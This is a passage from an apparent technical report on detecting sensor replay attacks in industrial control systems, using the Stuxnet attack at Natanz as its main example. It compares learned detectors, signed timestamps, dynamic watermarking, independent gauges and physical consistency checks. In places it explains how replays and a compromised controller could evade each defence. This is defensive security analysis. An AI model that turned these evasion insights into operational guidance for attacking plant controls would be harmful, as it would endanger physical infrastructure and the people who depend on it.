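A claim that a new detector withstands replay is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers made the replays. If they left some signals live, the detector may have found contradictions between the live and replayed signals. If they copied readings from a random hour, it may have reacted to a large jump in the readings when the replay began.

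### Training on replay examples

Engineers could perhaps train a detector on examples of replay. Erba and colleagues argue that training on attack examples does not apply to the detectors they tested, because these learn only from normal operation and the defender has no samples of attacks. This is true of their detectors, but it is a weak objection for replay, because an engineer can make thousands of examples by copying old readings over newer ones.

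The support vector machine provides some indirect evidence. Its designers trained it on normal data and on abnormal data produced by changing the PLC programs in a simulator. Full replay still reduced its recall to 0.00. A version that Erba and Tippenhauer trained on normal data alone had a recall of 0.10 under full replay, with a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent. Training on abnormal data gave no protection against replay, but that data contained accurate readings from a disturbed process, so this was not a test of training on replays.

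A classifier trained on replays would have to learn from whatever distinguishes the examples from normal data. Inside the recording there is nothing to learn, so it would learn the artefacts of the way the engineers made the examples. Suppose they create one-hour replays of a plant that reports once a second, and the classifier uses a 60-second window. Of the 3,600 windows that end during each replay, only the first 59 contain both live and recorded readings. If the classifier recognised all of these and nothing else, its recall would be

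59 / 3,600 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 per cent. Yet it would raise an alarm within the first minute of every attack. Recall would make a useful detector look worthless, which is another reason to report how many separate attacks a detector finds.

Whether this ability carries over to a real attack depends on the training examples. If the engineers copied readings from random times, most replays would begin with a large jump, and the classifier could learn to detect replays by those jumps. It might then miss a replay like Stuxnet's, which probably began with a small one. A classifier trained on 30-second loops might learn to detect repetition every 30 seconds and miss a 21-second loop, or a recording that never repeats.

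Engineers can check for this by testing the classifier on replays whose recording times, lengths and starting conditions differ from those in the training examples. A sharp fall in attacks detected would show that the classifier had learned peculiarities of its training set.

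## Proving that a reading is current: authentication and watermarking

A learned detector cannot identify old readings in a well-made recording, so a defender needs other evidence of when the sensor took them. A cryptographic signature on each reading and its timestamp can provide that evidence. Control engineers have developed a physical alternative, which sends the plant a secret signal and uses the plant's response to confirm that a reading is current.

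### Authenticity and freshness

A reading is authentic if it came from the right sensor and nobody has altered it since. It is fresh if the sensor has just taken it. A genuine pressure reading from yesterday is authentic but stale, and a replay can consist entirely of such readings.

To prove that a reading is authentic, a sensor can attach a signature, a string of digits calculated from the reading and a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot calculate the right signature for a changed reading. But the attacker can replay an old reading with its original signature, which is still valid, so the sensor has to sign something that also shows the reading's age.

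A sensor can show that a reading is current by signing it together with a timestamp or a challenge number. With a timestamp, the receiver rejects any reading older than, for instance, five seconds. The sensor and receiver need clocks that agree, and an attacker who can set the sensor's clock forward could collect signed readings for later use. With a challenge number, the receiver sends the sensor an unpredictable number to sign with its next reading. A replayed recording fails this check because it contains only responses to earlier numbers. This method does not need clocks, but the receiver must be able to send messages to the sensor.

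Many plants cannot add authentication or watermarking with their existing equipment. Erba and Tippenhauer note that industrial protocols typically have no authentication or encryption, because they must work with older devices and limited computing power. An analogue sensor that sends only a voltage cannot attach a signature.

### Signatures in the Stuxnet case

Authenticating the link from each sensor to the S7-417 at Natanz would not have stopped the replay. The sensors were sending genuine, current readings, so their signatures and timestamps would have passed the controller's checks. Langner found that Stuxnet substituted the recording later, in the controller's process image, which link authentication does not protect.

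Signing the data on the next link, from the PLC to the SCADA system, would not have helped either. The infected PLC would have signed the recorded values with a valid key and the current time, and the SCADA system would have accepted them as authentic and fresh.

It is better for the sensor to sign each reading along with the time, and for a separate monitor to check the signature and the time. The PLC can pass the signed message on but cannot change it undetected. The first snapshot that Stuxnet replayed was at least 20 seconds old, so a monitor that rejected readings more than five seconds old would have rejected it. The PLC could have withheld the messages instead, but the monitor could raise an alarm when readings are missing.

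This arrangement would have warned the operators but not directly protected the centrifuges. The control program would still have read its inputs from the falsified process image, and Stuxnet would still have controlled the valves, so someone or something outside the PLC would have had to act on the alarm. Erba and colleagues expect that fully authenticated sensor signals would eventually prevent the kind of concealment they tested, though with drawbacks for normal operation. Authentication would work only if the computer that checks the signatures is free of malware.

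A signature also does not show that a reading is correct. A monitor that received the signed raw signal and converted it independently would have avoided the effect of the de-calibration that Langner inferred. But if an instrument converts the signal before signing the result, anyone who changes its calibration can make it produce incorrect readings that are still authentic and current.

Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) argue in *Dynamic Watermarking* that network security can use keys and credentials to separate honest parties from outsiders, but that anyone with authorised access to a plant is also a potential attacker. They cite the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, where a former employee issued harmful commands. An attacker cannot easily get around the plant's physics, however. If an actuator secretly disturbs the process a little, true sensor readings must show the effect.

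### When a replay goes unnoticed

The idea of testing readings in this way grew out of an analysis that Mo and Sinopoli published in 2009. They asked when a replay would get past a standard detector, one based on a model of the plant rather than on training data. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, set out the analysis for a linear plant:

xₖ₊₁ = A·xₖ + B·uₖ + wₖ

yₖ = C·xₖ + vₖ

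Here x is the state of the process, u is the command, y is the sensor readings, w is random disturbances and v is measurement noise. The matrix A describes how the state develops, B how commands affect it, and C how the sensors measure it.

A Kalman filter estimates the state. At each step it predicts the next readings, compares them with what arrives and corrects its estimate by K times the difference. The controller then sets the command to L times the corrected estimate. The detector uses a chi-squared test, which adds up the squared prediction errors over a window, scaled by their normal size:

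g = Σ zᵢᵀ·S⁻¹·zᵢ

where z is the prediction error and S is its normal covariance. With m sensors, each term averages m in normal operation. The detector raises an alarm if g exceeds a threshold.

The attacker in this analysis can read and replace every sensor reading and add harmful commands, but needs no model of the plant. To find out what the filter does during a replay, combine its prediction and correction into one equation for the predicted state x̂:

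x̂ₖ₊₁ = (A + BL)(I − KC)·x̂ₖ + (A + BL)K·yₖ

During the replay, the filter receives the same readings y as it did when the attacker was recording. The last term is therefore the same on both occasions. If x̂′ is the prediction at the corresponding step of the recording, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

x̂ₖ₊₁ − x̂′ₖ₊₁ = M·(x̂ₖ − x̂′ₖ), where M = (A + BL)(I − KC)

*Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) makes the same comparison by treating the recording as the output of a time-shifted virtual copy of the plant.

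M generalizes the factor a in the earlier equation for the join between live and recorded data. M is stable if multiplying by it repeatedly shrinks any starting difference to zero. The detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate if M is stable and goes to one if M is unstable.

Take a plant with one signal, with A = B = C = 1, L = −0.5 and K = 0.6. Then

M = (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.6) = 0.2

If the two predictions differ by 10 units when the replay begins, they differ by 2 units one step later and by 0.0032 units after five steps, so the detector has only a few steps to react.

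The two factors in M also show why good engineering doesn't protect the plant here. In this example, a controller that corrects disturbances faster makes the first factor smaller, and a filter that relies more on new readings makes the second smaller. Both improvements make the effects of the switch fade sooner.

### Adding a watermark

The chi-squared test is passive because it only analyses the data it receives. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive detection can fail against attackers who know the plant's model and have access to some of its inputs and outputs. They propose active detection, in which the defender changes how the system operates in order to expose an attack.

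Mo and Sinopoli's watermark is a method of this kind. At each step the controller adds a small random number to the command, with an average of zero and a covariance of Q, and keeps it secret from the attacker:

uₖ = u*ₖ + Δuₖ

The filter knows the number and allows for it in its prediction. A live reading shows the effect of the current number, so the prediction errors stay at their normal size. A recorded reading shows the effect of an old one. The difference between the two predictions now becomes

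x̂ₖ₊₁ − x̂′ₖ₊₁ = M·(x̂ₖ − x̂′ₖ) + B·(Δuₖ − Δu′ₖ)

This difference never dies out, because every step adds a new mismatch. Each watermark, the current one and the recorded one, contributes a covariance U that satisfies

U = M·U·Mᵀ + B·Q·Bᵀ

Under replay, the average of each term in the test statistic therefore rises from m to

m + 2·tr(Cᵀ·S⁻¹·C·U)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor of 2 appears because the recording contains the effect of an old watermark that the filter does not expect, and lacks the effect of the current one that it does expect.

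In the one-signal plant, a watermark of variance q gives U = q/(1 − 0.2²), or about 1.04q. K = 0.6 is the best choice when the disturbances have variance 0.9 and the measurement noise has variance 1, and the prediction errors then have a normal variance of 2.5. The average therefore rises from 1 to 1 + 0.83q.

### Detection and control cost

The added noise makes the plant harder to control. Engineers often measure control performance by a weighted sum of squared process deviations and squared commands, where lower is better. In the example, L = −0.5 is the best choice if deviations have a weight of 0.5 and commands a weight of 1. The sum is then 1.2 without a watermark and 1.2 + 2q with one.

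Liu and colleagues show that the increases in cost and in the test statistic are both proportional to the watermark variance Q, so doubling Q doubles both increases. The time needed for detection changes faster than Q does. The table gives approximate figures for the example, where "steps" means the length of replay needed for a 90 per cent chance of detection with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

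| Watermark variance q | Rise in control cost | Average statistic under replay | Steps, chi-squared test | Steps, test that uses the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 10% | 1.05 | 7,200 | 350 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 1.5 | 100 | 40 |

At one reading a second, 7,200 steps take two hours, about as long as the longest wait in Stuxnet's valve attack. The chi-squared test is this slow because it uses only the size of the prediction errors. The defender also knows the current watermark, and can calculate the pattern of errors that would appear if the readings lacked it. The last column assumes a test that measures how closely the actual errors follow that pattern. Liu and colleagues describe the best possible test, the Neyman–Pearson detector, which uses both the pattern and the size.

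They also simulated a plant with three sensors, two control inputs and randomly generated matrices. They allowed the watermark to raise the control cost by 10 per cent. The attacker recorded 100 steps and then immediately replayed them, and the detection statistic was clearly higher during the replay. This was a single run, and the algorithm had already spent 10,000 steps learning the plant's parameters without an attack.

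*Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014), the journal version of the original analysis, likewise presents a trade-off between detection and control performance, and supports its results with simulations. A defender can improve this trade-off by choosing the watermark carefully. Liu and colleagues show that the optimal watermark can move all the actuators together in fixed proportions, so that the noise affects the readings as much as possible for a given loss of control performance.

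### An attacker inside the controller

The watermark must stay secret, and Stuxnet was inside the PLC that would probably have generated it. Stuxnet as built would still have failed a watermark check, because it replayed its recording regardless of the commands. But attackers who expected a watermark could read it from the PLC's memory, remove the old watermark's effect from the recorded readings and add the effect of the current one. Calculating those effects would require a model of the plant, and the main advantage of replay is that it doesn't need one.

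Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the original scheme fails against what Rubio-Hernán and colleagues call a cyber-physical adversary. They report two proposed remedies: using several watermarks instead of one, and using a detector that combines local controllers with a remote one. Neither remedy would keep the secret from malware in the device that generates the watermark.

Satchidanandan and Kumar have the actuators add the secret signal. In a plant like Natanz, each motor drive could make tiny random changes to its own speed, and a monitor with a record of those changes could look for them in the readings. A PLC replaying old speeds could not add the right changes, as long as the drive's secret was kept out of the PLC. Satchidanandan and Kumar allow the controller and actuator to share a device, but malware like Stuxnet could then reach the secret.

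Satchidanandan and Kumar's guarantee covers any false readings, not only replays. Even if every sensor is malicious and the sensors cooperate, they can stay undetected only if the distortion they add has an average power of zero. The proof assumes a linear plant with known parameters, a secure network and honest actuators. The average is taken over the long run, so the distortion from a two-hour attack followed by years of unaltered readings has an average power close to zero. They therefore also derive tests that work within a limited delay at a controlled false-alarm rate.

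Another difficulty is that the shut-off valves at Natanz could only be open or shut, so they had no setting to vary slightly. *Time Constant* (2024) puts the watermark in the timing of commands instead, which may solve this. Each command is sent after a short random delay, and the process must respond later by the same amount. But the PLC's clock generates the delays, so this method also assumes that the PLC is free of malware.

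### Little tolerance for added noise

Many plants run close to their limits, and operators may refuse to disturb them deliberately. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the disturbance. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* cites work that applies the watermark only periodically. This reduces the average disturbance, but only the passive test can detect a replay that falls between two watermarked periods.

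*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, to adjust the watermark's strength continuously. The reward accounts for control performance, energy use and detection. The watermark stays weak in normal operation and grows stronger when the detector finds signs of a replay. A defender can weaken the watermark only so far, because it must still reveal the first signs of a replay.

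Another approach watermarks the readings instead of the commands. In a scheme by Ferrari and Teixeira that Liu and colleagues describe, each sensor's output passes through a filter with secret settings, and a matching filter at the receiver restores the original values. The settings change from time to time, so old data no longer fit the receiver's filter. This does not reduce control performance, but a replay can go undetected while the settings are the same as when the attacker recorded the data. As with a signed link, if the PLC restores the values, malware can replace them afterwards.

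*Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) adds no noise. It assumes that signals travel over a noisy channel and detects replays using spectral estimation, a way of analysing the frequencies in a signal. Its abstract illustrates the method with a numerical example rather than a test on a plant.

### Slow and non-linear processes

A large tank barely responds to a brief random change in its inlet valve, and the next random change may cancel it. In the formula for U, the watermark's contribution depends on the square of its effect on the process, so if a command moves the reading only a tenth as far and nothing else changes, the test statistic rises a hundredth as much.

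A slower watermark can help because the process has time to respond before the signal changes direction. Liu and colleagues describe watermarks in which each value is correlated with earlier ones, and a design parameter sets how strongly. A stronger correlation gives the engineer more freedom to match the watermark to the plant, but it also makes the current value resemble recent ones, which would help an attacker who has a recording from a few moments ago.

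In a non-linear plant, the same watermark can have a large effect at one operating point and almost none at another, but the formulas above assume that A, B and C never change. Satchidanandan and Kumar concede that any system of practical interest is "most certainly non-linear", but argue that linear theory often provides principles that apply more widely. Aftabi and colleagues made their watermark adaptive mainly because they consider fixed watermarks a poor fit for machine tools, whose behaviour changes as they work.

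### Watermarks and learned detectors

The formal limit on detecting a full replay does not apply to a learned detector that receives the current secret watermark along with the readings. Only live readings vary with that watermark, so the detector's data have different distributions in normal operation and during the attack.

Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, built such a detector for a robot arm guided by a camera. No simple equation connects a motor command to the next camera image, so they use one neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and another to predict how those numbers will change, given the watermarked command. The detector adds up the prediction errors over time, so small but persistent errors eventually trigger an alarm. If the evidence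 persists, a supervisor brings the arm to a controlled stop.

Their analysis gives almost the same result as Mo and Sinopoli's. Under replay, the covariance of the prediction errors grows by the combined effect of the recorded watermark and the current one. This result depends on the network having learned how images respond to small changes in the command. It may not learn this from ordinary operating data, because the commands in that data follow from the readings and seldom vary independently. Operators who wanted to add a watermark to an existing detector would probably have to record new training data with the watermark switched on.

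The evidence from hardware is still limited. Parameshwaran and colleagues tested their detector in a simulation of an arm working near a person. Aftabi and colleagues used an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a physical stepper motor. They report rapid detection and a better balance between energy use and control performance than with fixed watermarks. Four researchers worked on both projects, so the two studies are not independent.

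*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) compared four detectors on a larger machine, a Segway robot following a path. Dynamic watermarking detected attacks that the chi-squared test and two other passive tests missed, and the robot followed its path as well as it did without the watermark. But the attacker added false values to the signals instead of replaying old ones. A wheeled robot also responds to commands far faster than most tanks or reactors, which makes a watermark easier to detect.

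Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the watermark and can falsify only the camera images. The robot's measurements of its own position and speed remain trustworthy, and the supervisor needs them to stop the arm safely. A monitor could also compare these measurements with the movement in the images, and might detect some replays without a watermark.

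## Independent and physically diverse sensing

A monitor can also compare one reading with another, such as a robot's position with its camera images. This needs no watermark or secret key, but it fails if the attacker has falsified both readings to match. Adding more instruments does not always prevent that.

### Redundancy, independence and diversity

Instruments are redundant if they measure the same thing, so that one can replace another that fails. A second measurement is independent of the first if its path to the monitor avoids any component that, if compromised, would also falsify the first. Two measurements are diverse if they reveal the same hazard through different physical quantities or different kinds of instrument. A plant can have any of these properties without the others.

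Three identical pressure gauges wired to one PLC are redundant, so if one sticks, the PLC can use the two that still agree. But they are not independent, because malware in the PLC can replace three readings as easily as one, and they are not physically diverse, because they all measure pressure in the same way.

A replay inside the PLC would not affect a second gauge with its own wire and display. But if engineers configure both gauges from the same laptop, malware on that laptop could change the calibration of both. Langner calls engineering computers a prime target because they carry code to controllers, including controllers with no network connection. He thinks the early version of Stuxnet reached its target either on such a computer or in a configuration file on a USB stick. To check that two gauges are independent, a designer therefore has to trace how each one gets its settings as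 well as how its readings travel.

A vibration sensor on a pump is physically diverse from the pressure gauge. It is also independent if it is read by a separate recorder that shares no configuration computer with the PLC and sends its data straight to the monitor. It is not redundant, because the PLC could not use vibration in place of pressure to control the pump.

Natanz had plenty of redundancy. Langner thinks Iran most likely used a version of the S7-417 built to keep running if one controller failed, and he found routines in Stuxnet for handling that version. He notes that redundancy and fault tolerance in safety systems are designed for reliability, not to withstand a cyberattack. The 21 pressure controllers on each cascade shared the same make and logic, so if Langner's de-calibration inference is right, the same tactic worked on all of them. These controllers also had their own pressure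 displays, but a worker reading one would presumably have seen the same falsely normal value.

The vibration sensors at Natanz measured a different physical quantity from the pressure sensors, but they were independent only during the speed attack, which did not compromise the controller they reported to. The sound of the rotors did not pass through any controller, so it was independent regardless of which one was compromised.

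### Common causes

Engineers install redundant instruments because two are much less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. If two gauges each have a 1 per cent chance of failing unnoticed in a year, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both do so is 1 in 10,000.

Real failures are often related. A flood, a bad batch of parts or a mistake in calibration can affect both gauges at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that a fraction β of each gauge's failures affects both. If p is the chance that one gauge fails and β is 0.05, then

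P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0006

The result is six times the first estimate, and most of it comes from the shared causes.

For ordinary faults, engineers can estimate β from maintenance records. Those records are little help against an attacker, who looks for the components that the instruments share. Someone who has falsified one of two identical gauges can probably falsify the other in the same way, and has a strong reason to do so, so β in effect rises towards 1. If each of 21 identical pressure controllers had an independent 1 per cent chance of being falsified, the chance of all 21 being falsified would be 10⁻⁴², but with an attacker the real chance may be close to that of falsifying one.

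Using physically different instruments may force an attacker to develop a second technique. Nobody can say how much this lowers the probability of a successful attack, so it is more useful for a designer to list the components that would falsify both readings if compromised.

### A second gauge on the tank

An invented example shows how much time an independent gauge can provide. A tank has a floor area of 2 m² and overflows at a level of 1.00 m. An attacker replays a steady level of 0.80 m while the tank gains 0.010 m³ of water a minute. The true level therefore rises by

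0.010 / 2 = 0.005 m, or 5 mm, a minute

and the tank overflows after 40 minutes.

The monitor subtracts the primary reading from the independent one. Each has random noise with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and the recording contains the same kind of noise as the live signal. The standard deviation of the difference is

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 mm

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the difference exceeds four standard deviations, or about 57 mm. The average difference reaches this limit after about 11 minutes, leaving 29 minutes to respond. In normal operation, with one comparison a minute and normally distributed noise, this limit produces a false alarm about once every 11 days.

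The table varies the noise and the rate of rise.

| Noise of each gauge | Rise in level per minute | Alarm limit | Limit reached after | Overflow after | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 5 mm | 57 mm | 11 min | 40 min | 29 min |
| 10 mm | 50 mm | 57 mm | 1.1 min | 4 min | 2.9 min |
| 30 mm | 5 mm | 170 mm | 34 min | 40 min | 6 min |
| 40 mm | 5 mm | 226 mm | 45 min | 40 min | None |

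Noise determines what share of the time to overflow passes before the check raises an alarm. With 10 mm of noise, that share is 28 per cent, however fast the tank fills. Above about 35 mm of noise, the alarm limit exceeds the 200 mm between the starting level and the rim. A fast rise is dangerous because it leaves less time to respond after the alarm. If an operator needs five minutes to reach a manual valve, an alarm 2.9 minutes before overflow comes too late.

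In the noisiest case, averaging the last ten differences reduces the limit from 226 mm to 72 mm if the noise varies independently from minute to minute. The alarm then comes after about 19 minutes instead of 45, even though the average lags behind the current difference by about four and a half minutes.

Averaging does not remove a constant error, and gauges drift. If the independent gauge in the original example drifts until it reads 30 mm too low, the true level must rise by 87 mm before the difference reaches the limit, which takes 17 minutes instead of 11. The drift also causes false alarms on about 3 per cent of normal comparisons, or some 43 a day. Operators would soon ignore the alarms or widen the limit. The plant therefore has to recalibrate the gauges regularly, preferably with a separate laptop for each.

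A disagreement between two gauges also doesn't tell the operator which one is right. Adding a third gauge and taking a majority vote helps only if at most one of the three reports through the infected PLC. If two do, their replayed readings agree and the vote discards the true one. Voting works against random faults because they seldom produce two matching wrong readings, but a replay can easily produce them.

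The safer rule is to treat the level as unknown and act on the more dangerous reading. For this tank, that means closing the inlet until someone has looked inside. This rule will occasionally cause an unnecessary stop, and in some plants stopping is itself hazardous. At Moerdijk, an automatic protection system made the accident worse by closing the gas discharge. An attacker could also tamper with the independent gauge to force a shutdown, and may not need network access to do it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, covers physical signals that affect a sensor despite being outside its intended range or from a different physical field than the one it measures.

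A float switch mounted at 0.90 m and wired directly to an inlet shut-off would be a simpler protection. It would act after 20 minutes without comparing sensor readings. It would not warn anyone that the main level gauge's reading was false, and it would do nothing if the attacker drained the tank instead. But drift in the main gauge could not affect it, and it would work even if nobody was watching the alarms.

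### Mass balances and pump curves

Some plants can check a reading without another gauge of the same kind, because the physics of the process links different measurements. In a tank, the change in the volume of water must equal what flowed in minus what flowed out. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes this check as a companion to a recurrent neural network that predicts the plant's readings. In slightly simplified notation, the check calculates

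r = |dV/dt − q_in + q_out|

where V is the volume, and q_in and q_out are the inflow and outflow. *BALLAST* estimates these flows from the states of the inlet valve and the pump.

In the tank example, the replayed level is steady, so dV/dt is zero. If the flow figures are true, 0.010 m³ more enters each minute than leaves, so r is 0.010. According to *BALLAST*, when the network agrees with the sensors but the balance fails, someone has manipulated the readings and the network's output reflects the manipulation. When the network disagrees with the sensors but the balance holds, the network is probably wrong. The second rule is risky against a replay that includes the flow signals, because a full set of old readings also satisfies the balance.

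*BALLAST* acknowledges that an attacker who falsifies the readings and the command logs together can make the balance hold, but it excludes this case because the attacker would need detailed access to the data archive and the control logic. Stuxnet had taken over the PLC that ran the control logic at Natanz, so protecting a plant from a similar attack requires at least one flow measurement from outside the PLC.

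The accuracy of the flow meters also matters. If about 0.1 m³ a minute flows through the tank and each meter has an error of 1 per cent, their combined error is about 0.0014 m³ a minute, so a surplus of 0.010 m³ a minute is easy to detect. At a flow of 1 m³ a minute, the combined error is about 0.014 m³ a minute, which is larger than the surplus. An independent level gauge would then be much better, because it measures the accumulated water directly.

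Pumps provide another cross-check. A centrifugal pump running at a fixed speed has a characteristic curve that relates the flow to the head, the pressure the pump adds, expressed as the height of a column of liquid. Anyone who knows the head can read the expected flow from the curve. In *How to Deliver Attack Payload via the Physics of the Process*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2017, Krotofil used this relationship to expose false readings on a working rig with a pump, a water tank, a flow meter and two valves.

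In her demonstration, a manipulated valve caused cavitation in the pump. Cavitation happens when low pressure at the inlet makes vapour bubbles form in the liquid. The bubbles collapse violently and can wear away the impeller. The valve and the pump had no electronic connection, so the valve affected the pump only through the water. The pump does not break immediately, so the attacker also has to keep engineers from finding the cause. In the demonstration, this meant falsifying the flow and valve-position readings.

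The flow meter reported 53.42 US gallons a minute (about 202 litres). Sensors on the pump showed a head of 34.3 feet, at which the pump's curve predicts 21 to 22 gallons a minute (about 80 to 83 litres). The reported flow was about two and a half times the predicted flow. A discrepancy that large is hard to attribute to wear or a slightly inaccurate pressure gauge, although where a pump's curve is flat, a small error in head can produce a large error in predicted flow.

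Krotofil then used the corrected flow to check the valves. A reduced flow meant that at least one valve was more closed than reported, but engineers would need more evidence to tell which one. A restricted inlet would cause cavitation, while a restricted outlet would put a different kind of stress on the impeller, so the rig's vibration and temperature sensors could help to distinguish them.

The check worked because the pressure readings were true. If an attacker had replayed the pressures and the flow together, the replayed values would have fitted the curve, since the pump had produced that combination earlier. The pump's sensors therefore have to be independent of the controller that reports the flow. Krotofil also stresses that commercial pump-monitoring systems only supply data that engineers can use to detect attacks. Small, cheap pumps usually have no such sensors.

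The pump's electricity supply could provide a reading that does not depend on those sensors. The power delivered to the water is

P = ρ·g·Q·H

where ρ is the density of water, g is gravitational acceleration, Q is the flow and H is the head. At the reported flow and a head of 34.3 feet, P is about 345 watts. If a separate meter showed the motor drawing only 250 watts, the reported flow would be impossible, because a pump cannot deliver more power than its motor takes in. This energy balance still needs a true figure for the head, and because pumps and motors waste some power, it can only rule out flows that are too high.

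### Sensors outside the control network

One power meter can monitor several machines. In *Securable Networks for Nonintrusive Sensor Fusion*, Langham, Moeller and colleagues (2023) describe detecting faults with current and voltage sensors at a building's or plant's electrical panel, instead of a meter on each motor. They caution that vibration and sound are hard to detect in the power signal, and that a small set of additional sensors may be necessary.

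Aoudi, Hellqvist and colleagues (2019) put sensors on the outside of industrial machines to measure physical properties that an attack is bound to change. They argue that a detector connected to the control system can itself be compromised. They support the idea with simulations and experiments on real machines. Duque Anton, Lohfink and Schotten (2019) considered microphones and similar sensors for industrial plants, but discussed their data set only conceptually.

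A sensor can also monitor the controller instead of the process. *Waves of Knowledge* compares power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as signals for detecting unusual behavior in a PLC's program, and tests both on injected code. Such a detector might have reacted to Stuxnet's changes to the controllers, but it could not have shown operators the gas pressure.

The cost of new sensors depends heavily on how the plant connects them. In *Preparing Industry for IIoT*, Green, Benton and Black (2026) explain that a conventional sensor needs a PLC input, wiring, new control code, a SCADA licence and supporting computers. A sensor used only for monitoring can do without most of these and run on cheaper equipment. They demonstrated this on a training model of a power plant, in which indicator lights showed whether a substation was on. Two light sensors beside the lights sent readings to a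 hobbyist microcontroller, which passed them to a small, separate computer that stored them.

The light sensors gave a range of brightness values where the PLC had only on and off, so the researchers had to adjust the data before comparing them. A more serious limit of the demonstration as a defence against replay is that the PLC itself switched the lights. In a real plant, a compromised PLC could keep an indicator light on after the equipment had stopped, so the sensor would have to measure the equipment itself. Green and colleagues also propose connecting the second network to outside networks, because it cannot send commands to the plant. This protects the PLC, but an intruder on the second network might still falsify the independent readings.

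Neighbouring PLCs can help check a sensor's readings without new sensors. *A Convolutional Neural Network-LSTM Based Physical Sensor Anomaly Detector* (Das, Werth and Morris, 2025) describes a simulated oil terminal in which twelve PLCs share their readings, and each uses a neural network to predict what its neighbours' sensors should report. This can expose a sensor tampered with before delivery, which a signature cannot do. Das and colleagues report that the system detected several attacks on multiple sensors. But they state that the system takes its data from the PLCs' memory, so it reads the false value if someone has altered a reading there. An attacker who infected all twelve PLCs from one engineering laptop could replay every reading the system uses.

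The control network's own traffic is another existing source of readings. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization*, found that over 95 per cent of the messages carrying process values in SWaT travel between control-level devices and do not appear in the SCADA records. Their program copies this traffic, finds messages that repeat regularly and identifies which bytes hold which readings. It recovered 12 of 13 values that one PLC exchanged with its neighbours, missing only the state of a valve that never moved.

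They then gave the recovered values to PASAD, the subspace detector that Erba and Tippenhauer had also tested. In one scenario, the SCADA system received normal-looking sensor readings while the control-level messages carried manipulated ones. The table gives the time to detection and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Data used by PASAD | F1 score | Accuracy | Time to detection |
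|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA readings only | 0.15 | 0.53 | 187 s |
| SCADA readings and recovered values | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 s |
| Both, with a check that they agree | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6 s |

With the agreement check, the system kept an uncertain alarm only if the SCADA reading and the recovered value behaved inconsistently. Sheng and colleagues report accuracy instead of a false-alarm rate, but a rough upper bound can be worked out from their scores, which imply that about 55 per cent of the test data was normal. With the check, the system misclassified 0.7 per cent of all the test data, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 1.3 per cent. Without the check, the rate could have been as high as 12 per cent.

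These are strong results for falsification between the PLC and the SCADA system, but the researchers constructed the attacks by combining normal SWaT recordings with values from earlier attacks. The agreement check would have missed the replay in Stuxnet's valve attack, as would any comparison of two copies from the same PLC. It also cannot read encrypted messages. Operators who want both this monitoring and authentication could sign messages without encrypting them.

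### A simple comparison or a learned detector

Engineers could feed an independent reading into the learned detector along with its other inputs. This turns a full replay into a partial one, but it may help less than it seems. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises Erba and colleagues as finding that replay performs poorly when the attacker controls less than 95 per cent of the inputs. If a detector receives 43 signals, as on BATADAL, and the plant adds one independent level gauge, an attacker who replays the original 43 still controls 98 per cent.

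Averaging the error over all the signals makes the problem worse. Suppose the model reconstructs the 43 replayed signals perfectly and expects the new gauge to match the replayed level. If the gauge differs by d, on a scale where 1 is a full tank, the mean squared error is d²/44. With the earlier threshold of 0.01, the detector raises an alarm only when

d > √(44 × 0.01) ≈ 0.66

The true level would have to rise by 0.66 m before the learned detector raised an alarm, but the tank overflows after a rise of 0.20 m. Comparing the two gauges directly required a rise of only 57 mm. A lower threshold or a separate limit for each signal would improve the learned detector, but a separate limit on the difference between the two gauges is the same as that direct comparison.

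Results from real plants also favour simpler methods. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared eleven detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates hot sodium, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. On the simulator, at the second of four levels of severity, classical methods reached a detection rate of 1.00 on six of seven disturbances, while neural networks reached 0.89 or better on two. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks had the lowest. Blakely did not test adding an independent gauge, so this evidence is only indirect. Wolsing's (2026) dissertation reviewed research on industrial intrusion detection and found a strong focus on complex methods with little justification.

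A simple comparison is also easier to act on. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* points out that an unexplained alert is of limited use to an operator who must decide whether to shut down a production line. If the alarm shows that two level gauges differ by 60 mm, the operator knows where to look.

Learned models are more useful when the second signal has no simple relationship to the first. No short formula converts the sound of a pump into its flow, but a model trained on recordings might estimate whether the pump is running normally, slowly or not at all. The monitor could then compare that estimate with the state the PLC reports. To keep the comparison independent, the model's live inputs should come only from the microphone. If the model also received the PLC's readings, it might learn to rely on them, and a replay could then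 change the estimate meant to detect it.

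## STPA-Sec constraints on feedback to a learned detector

An independent gauge protects a plant only if somebody acts on its reading even when the learned detector raises no alarm. Engineers can use STPA-Sec to work out which readings must arrive and by what route, and what should happen when they disagree. The invented example below is a vessel of pressurised gas with a PLC, an operator and a learned detector that reads the plant's data store.

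### The vessel and its controls

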